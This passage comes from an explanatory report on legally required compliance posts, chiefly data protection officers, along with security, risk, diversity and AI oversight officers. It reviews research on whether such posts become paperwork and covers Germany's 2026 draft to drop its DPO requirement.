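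Many firms released from the requirement would keep their DPO, which makes the average effect smaller. If only a quarter dropped the post, the two extra complaints per 1,000 released firms would amount to eight per 1,000 firms that dropped it. The supervisory authorities' registers of DPOs could show how many firms dropped the post.

Breaches are too rare at small firms to be a good measure of a DPO's effect. Suppose 1% of small firms report a breach each year and a DPO cuts that to 0.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 35,000 firms with a DPO and 35,000 without one. Complaints, and late replies to people who ask for their data, are more common and closer to a DPO's work.

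The notification studies relied on laws taking effect at different times in different places, and the same design could work for security chiefs. New York has required its financial firms to have a CISO since 2017, but the FTC's requirement for a Qualified Individual has applied to mortgage lenders and similar firms across the country only since June 2023. Researchers could compare breaches at New York lenders with breaches at similar lenders in other states between those dates.

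The New York rule also required many other things, such as penetration tests and yearly certificates, so the result would measure the combined effect of all its requirements. The exemption for firms with fewer than 20 staff might help separate the CISO's effect, but it also lifts several other requirements.

Regulators could run the cleanest test themselves. Slovenia's regulator, for example, could have emailed a random half of the public bodies without a registered DPO first, and the rest a year later. The two halves would have differed only by chance and by the email, so comparing their complaints and inspection results over that year would have shown what the extra DPOs achieved, at almost no additional cost. The delay would be hard to defend if the law already required a DPO, but a regulator with too few staff to write to everyone at once must choose some order anyway.

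Any of these designs would still need an outcome that does not depend on how hard the organisation looks for breaches. Identity theft complaints are one example. Researchers could also scan organisations' websites for flaws they should have patched, or count breaches that outsiders discover, such as when a bank traces fraudulent payments to one shop. To study DPOs, they could send each organisation the same request for a copy of personal data and record how long the reply takes and whether it is complete.

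## When does a required post turn into paperwork?

Angst and colleagues inferred from breach records that some hospitals had installed security technology mainly for show, but they did not observe how staff used it. Other researchers have interviewed the people who do such work or tracked hundreds of employers over decades. Many start from the ideas of Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law who studied how employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and brought her argument together in *Working Law* (2016).

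### How a policy becomes proof

The Act banned discrimination at work on grounds such as race and sex but did not clearly define "discrimination". Employers had to work out what the term meant and how to measure their own compliance, according to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, which summarises a 1992 article by Edelman.

Firms left compliance to personnel managers and in-house lawyers. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), the law professor Ari Waldman describes Edelman's account of what happened next. The professionals presented the law to management as a lawsuit risk. To reduce that risk, they created written policies, diversity offices, complaints procedures and training, and kept records of all of it. They also exchanged ideas with colleagues at other firms, which soon had the same measures.

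Gradually, people came to apply the law through employers' internal procedures. An employee who thinks she lost a promotion because she is a woman takes her complaint to the diversity officer, who may ask for evidence and pass the complaint to an internal panel. The panel may look like a court, but it gives her few of a court's protections, and its members work for the employer. If she sues, the employer can cite the procedure in its defence.

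In the last step, judges accept the procedure as evidence that the employer obeyed the law. Edelman found that judges first mentioned such procedures, then treated them as relevant, and eventually treated their existence as enough. The Supreme Court contributed to this. In 1986 it held that merely having a grievance procedure did not protect an employer from liability for sexual harassment, but suggested that a better one might have. In 1998 it created a defence for employers that had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, if the employee had unreasonably failed to use the help available.

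Everyone in this account could be acting in good faith. A personnel manager who protects her employer from lawsuits is doing her job, and a judge with a crowded docket has reason to welcome a quick way to tell careful employers from careless ones.

The court decisions give some support to the last step. *When organizations rule*, by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, argues that employers' structures became symbols of compliance within organisations first and influenced judges later. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) analysed a representative sample of federal opinions from the first 35 years after the Act. Employers were much more likely to win when the judge inferred from their policies and procedures that they had not discriminated, without examining whether those procedures worked. The direction of cause is uncertain, because a judge who already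 thinks the employee's case is weak may cite the employer's policies as an extra reason.

### A privacy office under the same pressures

Suppose a company sells a sleep-tracking app in Europe. The GDPR requires it to build in data protection "by design and by default", and to get "explicit" consent if it relies on consent to use health data. The company's privacy officer has to turn these phrases into instructions. She gets management's attention by pointing out that a fine can reach 4% of worldwide turnover, and management asks her how to avoid one.

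A data protection officer writes a forty-question form for engineers to complete before they launch a feature. One team wants to guess from sleep patterns which users drink heavily, and show them advertisements based on those guesses. An engineer answers every question, so the officer files the form and the team launches the feature. The form had no question about whether the company should make such guesses. If a user complains, the complaint goes to the office that accepted the form.

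When the regulator writes to the company, the company sends the file. Edelman's process is complete only if the regulator accepts the file as proof of compliance instead of examining the app.

European regulators have mostly not treated appointing a data protection officer (DPO) as enough. The Belgian regulator fined a company because its DPO was not independent, and the Dutch regulator fined a tax administration that ignored its DPO. The GDPR also doesn't give controllers that appoint a DPO anything like the American harassment defence. But if a regulator only checks whether each public body on a list has registered a DPO, a body can pass by naming somebody who has no time for the job.

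Waldman finds clearer signs of the last step in the United States. The FTC often orders companies that have misused personal data to obtain an outside assessment of their privacy programme roughly every two years. Unlike auditors, who gather evidence independently, these assessors may rely on what management tells them. Google's 2012 assessment cited the company's own answers as evidence that it had a process for identifying privacy risks. The FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook still allowed the assessor to work entirely from documents that Facebook supplied. Waldman accepts that the wider process is incomplete in privacy law and that it was too early to tell how far judges and regulators would defer.

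### What Waldman heard in technology companies

For the 2020 article, Waldman attended privacy industry conferences in the United States and abroad, interviewed people who worked in privacy, and sent a survey to technology companies and their suppliers. He also read trade journals and took part in webinars, partly because people may describe themselves more favourably to a researcher than to each other. The article also draws on 20 months of interviews with privacy officers, lawyers and engineers.

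Several privacy professionals told Waldman they knew the GDPR was about risks to individuals. But a deputy general counsel said many of the programmes he had seen were based more on risks to the organisation, such as fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. Of 13 compliance professionals, 11 agreed with an executive who said, "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us".

Engineers described reviews that rarely changed anything. A former Google employee remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". Three interviewees had the impression that the privacy team did not want to get in the way. Waldman's earlier research found that engineers often made privacy decisions case by case and prioritized speed, even at companies whose privacy officers had a more ambitious view.

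Privacy officers explained why they did not object more often. "We really serve two masters: the regulators and our bosses," said a former chief privacy officer in Chicago, who feared that the chief executive would sideline an officer who went too far. This officer did not have a European DPO's legal protection against dismissal, but even the GDPR would not have guaranteed an invitation to the next planning meeting.

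These interviews are better evidence of how a review becomes a formality than of how often it does. Waldman found some engineers through other interviewees, which tends to reach people who know each other and may share opinions. He tried to reduce this bias by also recruiting at engineering conferences and through mailing lists. People who attend privacy conferences are not typical of everyone who handles personal data, and former employees may judge their old employer harshly. The agreement of 11 out of 13 is also weaker evidence than it seems, since an officer who does excellent work would keep records too.

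Waldman's book *Industry Unbound* (2021) draws on nearly four years of interviews, surveys and field observation. The research included 125 interviews, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. The reviewer describes firms that employ sincere, well-trained privacy staff but limit their influence and redirect their work towards the firm's own goals, including data collection. Daniel Solove, another privacy law scholar, interviewed Waldman for the TeachPrivacy blog and disagreed with him in part. Solove considers many privacy programmes "generally a good thing" but thinks their shortcomings are serious and need attention.

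### The contrary finding

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan had reached a more hopeful conclusion a few years earlier. In *Privacy in Europe* (2013), they complained that debates about the EU's new regulation focused on legal texts and largely ignored what companies did. In another interview, they told Solove they had spoken to chief privacy officers in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the UK, as well as engineers at the same firms, regulators and other practitioners.

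The American privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan studied, whom others in the field regarded as leaders, considered the law a minimum. Several described themselves as stewards of customers' data and saw their main task as keeping customers' trust. Bamberger and Mulligan traced this attitude partly to the FTC's growing activity, and also to privacy advocates, the press and the rise of the profession. An officer who expected a regulator to ask whether a product had betrayed customers' expectations had to think about the product as well as the paperwork.

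*Privacy on the Ground*, first published in 2015, compares how companies in different countries manage privacy. Companies in Germany and the United States, where the rules were relatively ambiguous, had the strongest privacy management, with officers who took part in business decisions. In France and Spain, where the rules were more detailed, companies tended towards compliance processes that stayed separate from the business.

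The legal duty to appoint an officer cannot explain this pattern by itself. Germany had required most firms of any significant size to appoint one since 1977, while most American companies appointed theirs voluntarily. In France, where the post was optional, a company that appointed an officer to reduce its filing had a reason to judge the officer by the filing. This may partly explain the pattern, but a comparison of five countries cannot separate its effect from those of differences in industry, culture or regulators' budgets.

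### Different firms, periods or interviewees

The two research projects covered partly different periods. Bamberger and Mulligan finished theirs before the GDPR was final. Waldman conducted interviews while companies were preparing for it or had just begun to apply it, and much of the companies' work consisted of producing the records it requires. The GDPR may have pushed even good privacy offices towards paperwork, at least for a while. Repeating Bamberger and Mulligan's interviews in the same firms would test this.

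The choice of firms and interviewees probably explains more of the disagreement. Bamberger and Mulligan sought out leading privacy officers, who are unlikely to work for companies that ignore them, so their results show what an officer can achieve in a company that gives the post standing. Waldman also heard from people further down, including engineers who had to turn privacy policies into products. Bamberger and Mulligan did interview engineers, but in firms with leading officers. A chief privacy officer can sincerely describe an ambitious policy while an engineer several levels below remembers only a form.

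In *Privacy Law in Practice*, Gulati-Gilbert finds grounds for both optimism and alarm in the interview research on privacy compliance, since the profession is growing and knowledgeable but the way organisations work holds it back. That view is compatible with both interview projects, but they relied on what people said about their own or their colleagues' work. Neither measured outcomes, such as how much unnecessary data a firm collected or how it treated people who asked for copies of their records.

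Scholars still disagree about the effects of vague law. Edelman and Waldman think vagueness lets firms choose a convenient meaning, while Bamberger and Mulligan found the strongest practices where the rules left firms the most discretion. Some of Waldman's own interviewees wanted more specific rules. One chief privacy officer said a clear rule made it possible to go to the executives and say, "look, we have to do this".

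The effect of a vague rule may depend on the officer's standing in the company. If the chief executive already trusts the officer, a duty to act reasonably gives the officer influence over every new product, because somebody has to judge what is reasonable. An officer whom nobody consults needs a rule that managers cannot reinterpret, such as a ban on selling health data without consent. Few studies test this directly, and for privacy officers it is still a guess.

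The researchers also judge the FTC differently. Waldman notes that it brought only about ten privacy cases a year and usually settled them. But American privacy lawyers read each settlement closely for clues about what the commission expects. Ten cases a year may be enough to worry a company whose lawyers follow them, but the FTC learns little from them about what most other companies do.

### What happened when employers assigned responsibility for diversity

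*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) is a statistical study of workplace discrimination, Edelman's subject. It covers 708 private workplaces in the United States from 1971 to 2002. Larger employers must report the race and sex of their staff to the federal government every year. The researchers combined these reports with a survey of personnel managers about which diversity programmes their workplaces had used and when each one started.

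They compared each workplace with itself before and after it adopted a programme, so permanent differences between employers don't affect the results. They also adjusted for many things that changed over time, such as size, the local labour force and the other programmes in use. The table gives the average share of managers from each group just before a workplace adopted a programme, and then the estimated share with the programme in place.

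| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | 23.0% to 26.2% | 1.4% to 1.8% | 2.0% to 2.2% |
| Full-time diversity staff | 15.7% to 17.1% | 1.4% to 1.6% | 2.1% to 2.4% |
| Affirmative action plan | 13.2% to 14.2% | 1.7%, no change | 2.4% to 2.5% |
| Mentoring | 21.6% to 21.5% | 1.7% to 2.1% | 2.1% to 2.2% |
| Networking programmes | 19.3% to 20.6% | 1.4%, no change | 2.0% to 1.8% |
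| Diversity ratings for managers | 16.0% to 16.8% | 1.7%, no change | 2.4% to 2.2% |
| Diversity training for managers | 19.4%, no change | 1.7% to 1.6% | 2.2% to 2.3% |

The changes for white women and black men after mentoring, and for black men after training, were too small to distinguish from chance.

Committees, full-time staff and affirmative action plans all made particular people responsible for setting goals and checking progress, but only the first two were followed by gains for all three groups. Training was far more common than either by 2002 but did little on average. Kalev and colleagues explain this with the sociologist Max Weber's idea that executives who want to achieve a specialised goal must appoint specialists and give them authority. Otherwise, managers busy with production and sales carry on as before, whatever the company has announced.

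Edelman regards these offices as possible symbols, and Kalev and colleagues saw reasons to believe that employers adopted diversity programmes as window dressing or protection against lawsuits. The offices still seem to have made a difference, at least on average. They may have done so through recruitment. An earlier study by Edelman and Stephen Petterson found that equal opportunity departments did not increase diversity directly, but expanded recruitment programmes that did.

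The gains were small in absolute terms. A committee raised the share of black women among managers by about 30%, but the starting share was so low that this meant four more per thousand managers. The federal reports put everyone from junior managers to the chief executive in one category, so the researchers could not tell whether anyone reached the top.

Some of the effect may also come from employers who were already changing. Kalev and colleagues looked for changes two and three years before each adoption, and repeated the analysis using only workplaces that eventually adopted the programme. Neither test altered the results much. But if a new chief executive set up a committee and promoted more women in the same year, the analysis would attribute the promotions to the committee.

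The study also covers something close to a mandate. During those years, an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies with large enough federal contracts to write an affirmative action plan. The government told them to make a member of staff responsible for the plan, with authority, resources and access to top management. Management did not become more diverse after a company won a contract. But after an inspection by the federal agency that enforced these duties, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by about 8%, and the odds for black men rose by a similar amount. After a discrimination lawsuit, the odds rose by about 15% for white women and by 3% to 5% for black women and black men.

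Training also worked differently for contractors. After employers without a federal contract introduced it, the odds fell by about 9% for white women and 11% for black women. Among contractors, the odds rose by 11% for white women and 9% for black men. Kalev and colleagues suggest that employers take a programme more seriously when a regulator may examine the results and someone inside the organisation is responsible for them.

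The results do not support the FTC's revised rule in favouring a single named person over a group. Committees did at least as well as full-time staff for white women and black women, and nearly as well for black men. Their members came from several departments and could take decisions back to their own teams. But a privacy committee would find it harder to know whether it was succeeding. An employer can count its female managers every year and report the number to the government, while there is no equally simple count of unlawful uses of personal data.

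### Chief risk officers and riskier banks

Around the turn of the century, regulators introduced policies to control risk-taking by banks. Many banks appointed a chief risk officer, an executive who oversees the risk of large losses. Frank Dobbin, who worked on the diversity study, links these appointments to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 in the abstract of a talk, UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015). Congress passed the Act after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies.

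After banks appointed chief risk officers, their holdings of new and complex derivatives rose sharply. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower repays a loan. Banks can use them to reduce risk or to take on more. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) argue that the risk officers encouraged the increase. According to *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017), by the software company Ncontracts, their study covered the 157 largest American banks, and those with a chief risk officer were far more likely to have too much exposure to the riskiest new derivatives.

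Part of their explanation is that risk experts had come to see the job as maximising "risk-adjusted returns", the profit a bank earns for the amount of risk it takes. Suppose a bank's board allows it to risk losing up to $100 million in a bad month, and its traders usually stay below $60 million. A cautious officer sees the remaining $40 million as a safety margin, while one maximising risk-adjusted returns may see it as a missed chance to earn more. Derivatives make it easier to approach the limit without crossing it. The bank still obeys its rule, but it has less room for error if it has underestimated the risk.

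Kim Pernell said in an American Sociological Association press release that the experts believed the margin for error did not serve shareholders, and that they promoted derivatives as a way to take as much risk as was allowed.

Pernell told the University of Toronto that creating a senior risk post also gave other managers at the bank the impression that somebody was already dealing with risk, so they had less reason to control their own risky behaviour. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin base this on research into moral licensing, the tendency to feel freer to do something questionable after doing something responsible.

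At the banks, appointing one person may have given everyone else a reason to assume the task was done, which runs counter to the FTC's argument for a single responsible person.

A bank that planned to trade more derivatives had good reason to hire a risk officer first, so the plan may have caused both the appointment and the trading. The licensing explanation is also less certain than the link between the appointments and the derivatives, because it is hard to observe managers relaxing in response to someone else's appointment.

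Conflict-of-interest rules like the GDPR's would not necessarily have helped, because the chief risk officers' aims came from their profession and not from other duties. Something similar can happen in privacy, where Waldman found officers who used "risk" to mean the chance that the company would be fined. Such an officer can have no other job and take no instructions, yet still protect the company instead of the people whose data it holds.

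### Conditions for a working post

*Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's book, raises the question of when symbolic structures might be effective. The cases so far suggest six conditions. In the table, "shown" means researchers found the link across many organisations after adjusting for other differences, but without running an experiment. "Inferred" means the condition rests on interviews, single cases or reasoning.

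| Condition | Evidence | Shown or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The officer hears about plans before managers decide | Leading officers interviewed by Bamberger and Mulligan took part in business decisions; engineers told Waldman about reviews that changed little | Inferred |
| The officer has enough time, money and staff | Full-time diversity staff were followed by gains, but Kalev and colleagues did not compare them with part-time staff | Inferred |
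| Somebody outside checks what the organisation does | Federal inspections were followed by more diverse management | Shown for diversity, inferred for privacy and security |
| The organisation suffers if it breaks the law | Discrimination lawsuits were followed by more diverse management | Shown for diversity, inferred for privacy and security |
| The officer's own aims match the law's | Banks with a chief risk officer held more risky derivatives | The link is shown, the reason inferred |
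| Other managers remain responsible | Pernell and colleagues think that bank managers relaxed once someone else had the job | Inferred |

Access to decisions may matter more than the size of the officer's budget. At the company with the sleep app, an officer who attends the meeting where somebody first suggests guessing who drinks heavily can object before the team has spent any money. If she first learns of the idea from a completed form, her objection would delay a finished feature. More staff would help her read the forms faster, but the feature would already be built. Resources become the main obstacle when an officer is invited to the meetings but has only two hours a week to attend them, as some Croatian DPOs did.

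The outside check has the best evidence behind it, but much depends on what the checker looks at. Federal inspectors could see from annual reports how many women and black people an employer had promoted. Google's assessor relied on Google's description of its own programme. Waldman recommends replacing such assessments with independent audits, and having executives sign them under threat of civil or criminal penalties. He doubts this would be enough, because private auditors also tend to develop their own idea of what is acceptable.

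The diversity study tested consequences for employers, not for the officers personally, so it doesn't support either prosecuting security chiefs or exempting them. Penalties can also encourage the behaviour that Waldman criticises. If a regulator mostly fines companies that cannot produce an impact assessment, companies that fear a fine will produce more of them. The company with the sleep app could have a complete set and still be guessing which of its users drink, and it has little reason to stop unless the regulator also penalises the guessing.

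## Why do some governments want to drop the requirement?

A data protection officer's job can amount to filling in forms, which makes it an obvious target for a government that wants to cut paperwork. Germany has required company data protection officers since 1977 but has gradually narrowed the duty, and its interior ministry now wants to abolish the national requirement. Britain nearly replaced the officer with a senior manager but dropped the plan.

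### From ten people to twenty to none

Until November 2019, a German firm needed a data protection officer if at least ten people constantly worked on automated processing of personal data, which in practice covers most people who work at a computer. Parliament then raised the number to 20, mainly to reduce the burden on small firms and voluntary associations. The law firm Loschelder (2024) describes a later proposal to raise it to 50.

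In July 2026 the leaders of the governing coalition agreed to reduce the number of company officers, as part of a package of 34 reforms. The interior ministry's draft of 27 November would remove the national duty entirely from 1 January 2028. The change is in Article 4 of a bill on administrative procedure, which mainly provides that permits count as granted if the authority has not decided within three months. de lege data's *Bürokratieabbau per Hintertür* (2026), a post on a German data protection law blog, notes that the ministry's announcement of the bill does not mention the change.

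The draft would remove other triggers besides the staff threshold. At present, a firm of any size also needs a DPO if its processing requires a data protection impact assessment, or if it processes personal data commercially to pass them on or for market and opinion research. Under the draft, private organisations would need a DPO only if they met the GDPR's own test of large-scale monitoring or large-scale use of sensitive data. Some hypothetical organisations would be affected as follows.

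| Organisation | Now | From 2028 under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler with 25 office staff | Must designate a DPO | No duty |
| Ten-person company that scores job applicants for a few employers | Must designate one if the scoring requires an impact assessment | Probably no duty, because the scale is small |
| Polling firm with eight staff | Must designate one | Only if it handles sensitive data, such as political opinions, or monitors people on a large scale |
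| Chain of clinics with 90,000 patients | Must designate one | Must designate one |

The second firm matters most to the argument. It currently needs an officer because its processing is risky, whatever its headcount. Under the GDPR, a controller must seek the DPO's advice on an impact assessment only if it has designated a DPO. After repeal, this firm would still have to assess the risks to applicants but could do so without independent advice.

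The draft would also narrow the special protection against dismissal. From 2028, the just-cause rule at issue in the Leistritz case would apply only where EU law requires the post. The wholesaler's officer would keep the GDPR's weaker protection, but the firm could dismiss the officer in a genuine restructuring. The draft contains no transitional rule for officers already in post, according to de lege data. Their duty of confidentiality and right to refuse to testify would remain.

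The firm's other obligations would not change. It would still have to keep a record of its processing, report breaches, sign contracts with suppliers that handle its data, answer people who ask for their data, and be able to prove that it complies. de lege data predicts that many firms will assume they have no data protection duties without an officer, and that their bosses will find out that they do.

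The bill is at an early stage, and the Bundestag has yet to vote on it. Seyfferth (2026) reported in *BMI plant* on 23 November that the cabinet was due to consider it on 2 December. On 3 December, de lege data still described it as a ministry draft.

### Britain's manager in place of an officer

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, so it could change the rules on DPOs without agreement from other countries. In September 2021 the government consulted on removing the duty to designate a DPO. It argued that some organisations, especially small ones, struggled to find someone who had the right skills and was independent enough of other duties. Most respondents on this point opposed the change. They feared that expertise would be lost and that people would have less confidence in how organisations used their data.

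The government put a modified version in the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which it introduced in July 2022 and replaced with a revised bill in March 2023. The bill would have required public bodies, and organisations whose processing was likely to pose a high risk to people, to name a "senior responsible individual" from their senior management. This person could have delegated the work, and would have had to delegate any task that would create a conflict of interest.

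The British bill would have given the role to a senior manager, whereas the GDPR keeps the DPO out of decisions about how the organisation uses data. A senior manager controls money and hears about new projects early, while many DPOs do neither. But the same manager would have been responsible for checking decisions that they or their closest colleagues had made. The bill dealt with this conflict through delegation, but an expert who did the delegated work could have ended up several levels below the board.

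British companies with customers in the EU would have gained little. If they met the GDPR's test for requiring a DPO, they would still have needed one for their European business, as well as a senior responsible individual in the UK. One person could hardly have held both posts without a conflict of interest.

In March 2023 the government estimated that the bill would save the UK economy £4.7 billion over ten years. That figure covered the whole bill, which also dealt with cookies, scientific research and digital identity, so it is not an estimate of what DPOs cost.

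The bill lapsed in May 2024, when Parliament was dissolved for a general election. The next government reused much of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 but left out the senior responsible individual, so British organisations still designate DPOs under the original test.

### What the officer costs

Germany has not given a clear figure for the savings from dropping the officer requirement either. Seyfferth reports expected savings of €226 million from the administrative procedure bill, but links them to the permits. A government report to the Bundestag sets a target of cutting firms' bureaucracy costs by 25% (about €16 billion). Abolishing the DPO duty would contribute to that target, though how much depends on what firms do afterwards.

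Suppose the wholesaler pays an outside DPO €300 a month, or €3,600 a year. In 2028 it ends the contract, and a manager whose time costs €60 an hour takes over the records, contracts and requests from customers. If this takes four hours a month, it costs €2,880 a year and the firm saves €720. If it takes six, the firm spends €720 more than before. The firm saves the whole €3,600 only if nobody does the work, and then it is probably breaking the law. An official estimate that counted the officer's fee as the saving would mostly be counting the cost of work that the firm still has to do.

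The calculation is different for a firm whose officer does little. The wholesaler may be paying for a yearly report to a director in the next room, a training certificate for staff who handle only addresses and invoices, and a copy of a register the accountant already keeps. Repeal would remove some of these costs, since a firm without a DPO needs no report from one. Small firms feel such costs more than large ones, because a company with 2,000 office staff can spread an officer's salary over all of them.

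Supporters of repeal are also right that headcount is a poor measure of risk, as the earlier examples of a construction company and a fertility clinic showed. Most EU countries manage without a headcount rule, and German firms that compete with Austrian or Dutch ones can reasonably ask why they need an officer when their competitors do not. This is a good argument against the threshold of 20, but not for the draft's removal of the impact assessment trigger, which depends on risk rather than headcount.

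### What firms tell their trade association

The figures German politicians hear most often come from Bitkom, the digital industry association. In Bitkom's *Wirtschaft will Entlastung beim Datenschutz* (2026), published in September, nine in ten companies called for reform of the GDPR and its supervision. They named documentation as the main burden, and half said data protection hindered their use of AI. In Bitkom's *Datenschutz stoppt Innovationen in 6 von 10 Unternehmen* (2026), published in November, four in ten reported having to give up innovation plans repeatedly or often. Almost half said the GDPR kept them from using innovations available abroad.

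Bitkom's members sell digital products and would benefit from freer use of data, and the companies in its surveys were judging rules that restrict them. Such companies know how the rules burden them but have less reason to notice the harm the rules prevent. In *Alle Jahre wieder* (2026), the trade site speicherguide compared the September results with Bitkom's earlier surveys and found many of the complaints almost unchanged for years. It also disputed that data protection prevents projects.

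The surveys are weak support for dropping the DPO requirement in particular. The documentation that firms complain about comes mainly from the GDPR, which the German draft cannot change. A firm without a DPO would still have to keep the same records, with one fewer person who knew how.

### The reply from officers and regulators

The officers' professional association, the BvD, made that point about the coalition's plan in July. Its *Berufsverband zum Regierungspapier* (2026) argues that having fewer company officers would make compliance much more expensive for firms and increase legal uncertainty and directors' liability risk. The BvD wants risk, not company size, to decide how much a firm must do. In 2019 Ulrich Kelber, then the federal data protection commissioner, similarly objected to the higher threshold because firms would lose expertise while their duties stayed the same.

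The BvD's members would lose contracts and jobs if the requirement were dropped, so its forecast of higher costs deserves the same suspicion as Bitkom's complaints. The wholesaler's costs would rise only if its manager were much slower than the officer. But anyone can check the GDPR to test the claim that the duties remain. Loschelder, writing about the proposed threshold of 50, likewise called the designation a formality that does not change a firm's substantive obligations.

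How much expertise firms would lose is less certain. Outside officers paid to do nothing, like those von dem Bussche described, had no expertise to offer, so a firm that dropped one would lose only the false belief that somebody was taking care of the matter. A firm that dropped a good officer would lose real expertise, and the director who has to replace the officer may not know which kind the firm had.

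State regulators have mostly criticised a broader plan in the coalition's July package, which was to press the EU to exempt small and medium-sized firms from the GDPR altogether. *Schwarz-Rot will 99 Prozent der deutschen Unternehmen vom Datenschutz ausnehmen* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports that, by official figures, 99.3% of German companies were in that category in 2023. Tobias Keber, the regulator in Baden-Württemberg, objected that the category includes both a tradesman with a few customer addresses and a small health company with large amounts of very sensitive data. The plan would exempt the fertility clinic with 30 staff, which would almost certainly still need a DPO under the November draft.

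Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection regulator, proposed easing the burden on small firms in another way, by making software suppliers legally responsible for designing products that comply. A small firm is responsible for how its office software uses data, but neither the firm nor its officer can change the software. Her proposal would remove some of the compliance work, while abolishing the officer would only shift that work to someone else.

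### Fewer officers and a reorganised regulator

Germany originally relied on an officer inside the firm so that the state would have less to inspect. Without that officer, more depends on the regulator, which the government also plans to reorganise. On 2 December the cabinet adopted key points for moving the supervision of businesses from the 16 state authorities to the federal commissioner. *Bund will Datenschutzaufsicht beim BfDI bündeln* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes them as a two-page basis for a reform of the data protection act. The reform is due in 2027, and the key points do not include the exemption for small and medium-sized firms.

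The state regulators call the plan legally unsound and costly, although they would lose much of their own work under it. They estimated that the federal office would have to grow from 430 posts to about 900. Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Bundesregierung will Länder beim Datenschutz entmachten* that the federal commissioner at the time estimated a much smaller increase, between the high tens and the low hundreds. The key points give no number and make the plan subject to funding. Regulators already receive so many complaints that they rarely start inspections on their own initiative, and the wholesaler's manager could bring them questions that an officer used to answer.

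### The EU package

Germany can abolish only its own requirement to appoint a data protection officer, and the European Commission has not proposed abolishing the one in the GDPR. The Commission's main reform package, the Digital Omnibus of November 2025, leaves the GDPR's articles on data protection officers (37 to 39) unchanged. An earlier proposal, from May 2025, does not change them either. It would exempt most organisations with fewer than 750 employees from keeping records of processing, unless the processing is likely to pose a high risk.

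Both would reduce the compliance work that DPOs help with. The Digital Omnibus would require firms to report a breach to the regulator only if it was likely to pose a high risk to people, and would give them 96 hours instead of 72. It would also introduce a common EU template for impact assessments. At the end of November 2026, Bitkom was still pressing for the package to allow more data use. If the Omnibus changes pass, the wholesaler's manager would have less to take over in 2028, which strengthens the case for repeal at low-risk firms. Firms with risky processing would keep most of their duties.

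### What a repeal could reveal

While the law requires an officer, nobody can tell which firms would pay for one anyway. From 2028 the wholesaler could choose, and its choice would be informative because a voluntary DPO brings the same obligations as a compulsory one. Firms that still appoint one presumably get something in return, such as the contracts that French DPOs said their role helped to win.

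Regulators could count these firms using the DPO contact details that organisations must give them. The count could mislead in both directions. Some firms would keep an officer out of habit, or because they were unsure whether the GDPR's test covered them. Others would keep the same person under a title such as "privacy manager" to avoid the legal obligations, and the register would not distinguish them from firms that had dropped the work.

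Comparing complaints before and after a change in the threshold would be more useful. The threshold changed in 2019, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison. If the duty ends at about the same time as complaints move from 16 authorities to one, the numbers could change because the new office records complaints differently. For a fair comparison, the state authorities would have to agree on a common way of counting before the transfer and keep their old figures.

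Even a reliable count of voluntary officers would measure only how useful firms find the post. The impact assessment is meant to protect the job applicants whom the ten-person company scores, and they have no say in whether the company keeps its officer.

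## Which AI rules require a named responsible person, and how do they compare?

Under the German draft, the ten-person company that scores job applicants could drop its data protection officer from 1 January 2028. If it uses AI for the scoring, the EU's AI Act will require it, from a month before that date, to put particular people in charge of that system. The Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI according to its risks.

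### Overseers under Article 26 of the AI Act

The AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and school admissions. Article 26 requires organisations that use AI in these ways ("deployers") to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need.

The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed it that year. It now starts on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys.

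At the scoring company, the overseer might be an employee who reads the software's rankings before they go to the employer. She has to know what the software does badly, notice odd results and be able to override them. The company must stop using the software and inform the supplier and the regulator if it has reason to think the software endangers people's safety or rights.

A person assigned under Article 26 of the EU AI Act to oversee software that ranks applications has authority over its results, but not over the decision to buy it. The article does not require her to report to the directors, and it does not protect her from dismissal as the GDPR protects a DPO. The company need not give her name to a regulator, and the Act does not set how much time she must have for the work. If she reviews 300 applications in an eight-hour day, she has about a minute and a half for each and will probably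 accept most of the rankings.

Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, the supplier must declare in writing that it meets the Act's requirements, and a named person must sign the declaration. The declaration resembles the certificate that New York requires from banks, but it covers one product and the supplier chooses who signs.

### Chief AI officers in US agencies

The main American mandate covers the federal government's own use of AI. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) first required agencies to have a chief AI officer in memo M-24-10, issued in March 2024 under President Biden. By that July, at least 57 agencies had appointed one, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

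In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced the memo with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB)'s M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, but kept the post. The White House list of OMB memos shows no replacement for M-25-21 through June 2026.

In a large department, the officer must hold a senior executive or equivalent position. The officer advises the head of the agency on AI and must be senior enough to deal regularly with the deputy secretary, the second in command. An agency may give the job to an existing official, such as its CIO, who has "significant expertise in AI". Greg Barbaccia, the government's top technology official, was both federal CIO and Chief AI Officer until his planned departure at the end of August 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Greg Barbaccia to leave federal CIO role at end of August*.

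Combining the posts saves a salary and gives the AI officer control over computer systems. But it creates a worse form of the conflict that Steve Katz saw when security chiefs reported to the CIO, because the same person wants the new system running and checks whether it is safe.

The memo requires the officer to promote AI across the agency and to oversee how the agency manages the risks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the memo described the officers as "change agents", which emphasizes promotion.

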